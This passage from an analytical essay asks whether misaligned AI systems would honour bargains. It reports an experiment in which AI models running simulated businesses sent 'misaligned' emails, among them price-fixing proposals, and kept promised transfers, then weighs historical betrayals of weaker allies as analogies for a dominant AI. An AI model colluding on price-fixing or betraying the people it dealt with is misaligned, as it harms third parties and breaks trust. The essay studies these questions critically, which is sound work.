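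Some emails also contained promises to transfer money or goods. The models kept 56.9 per cent of these promises in misaligned emails and 31.5 per cent in neutral ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 83 per cent and 29 per cent. All four models with enough promises of both kinds to compare showed the same pattern, though with so few models it could be chance.

"Misaligned" here describes an email, not the lasting goals of the model that sent it, so the difference does not show that scheming AIs are more reliable partners. A model that proposes a price-fixing deal may send the promised goods simply so that the deal goes ahead. Li and colleagues did not set out to test this, and their data do not show what caused the difference.

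The experiment is even weaker evidence about a dominant AI. The businesses had to keep dealing with one another, the promises were about small transfers, and no model could take over the market and stop paying. More capable models were no more likely to send misaligned emails to weaker ones, but their advantage was far smaller than an occupier's over an occupied country. All the partners were AIs, so the game did not test how a model treats people who have helped it.

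### Arguing from one regime

The German cases come from one regime, which was unusually violent, was largely controlled by one man and never won its war. In his interview with Patel, Shulman used the example of the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Most of the fighters who overthrew the Aztecs were local people, and the Spaniards gradually subjugated these allies too. Patel added the East India Company, which sided with some Indian kingdoms against others as it expanded.

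These cases seem to confirm the German one, but people remember them partly because they ended in betrayal, so they do not show how often strong powers betray weak allies. To estimate that, a historian would have to collect such bargains without knowing how they ended, including the less memorable ones that both sides kept.

Even a good estimate might not apply to AI. Germany was much stronger than France after 1940, but it still needed French officials, farmers and factories. Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. He thinks models of strategic conflict do not apply to dramatically stronger systems, just as they do not apply to people who step on ant-hills.
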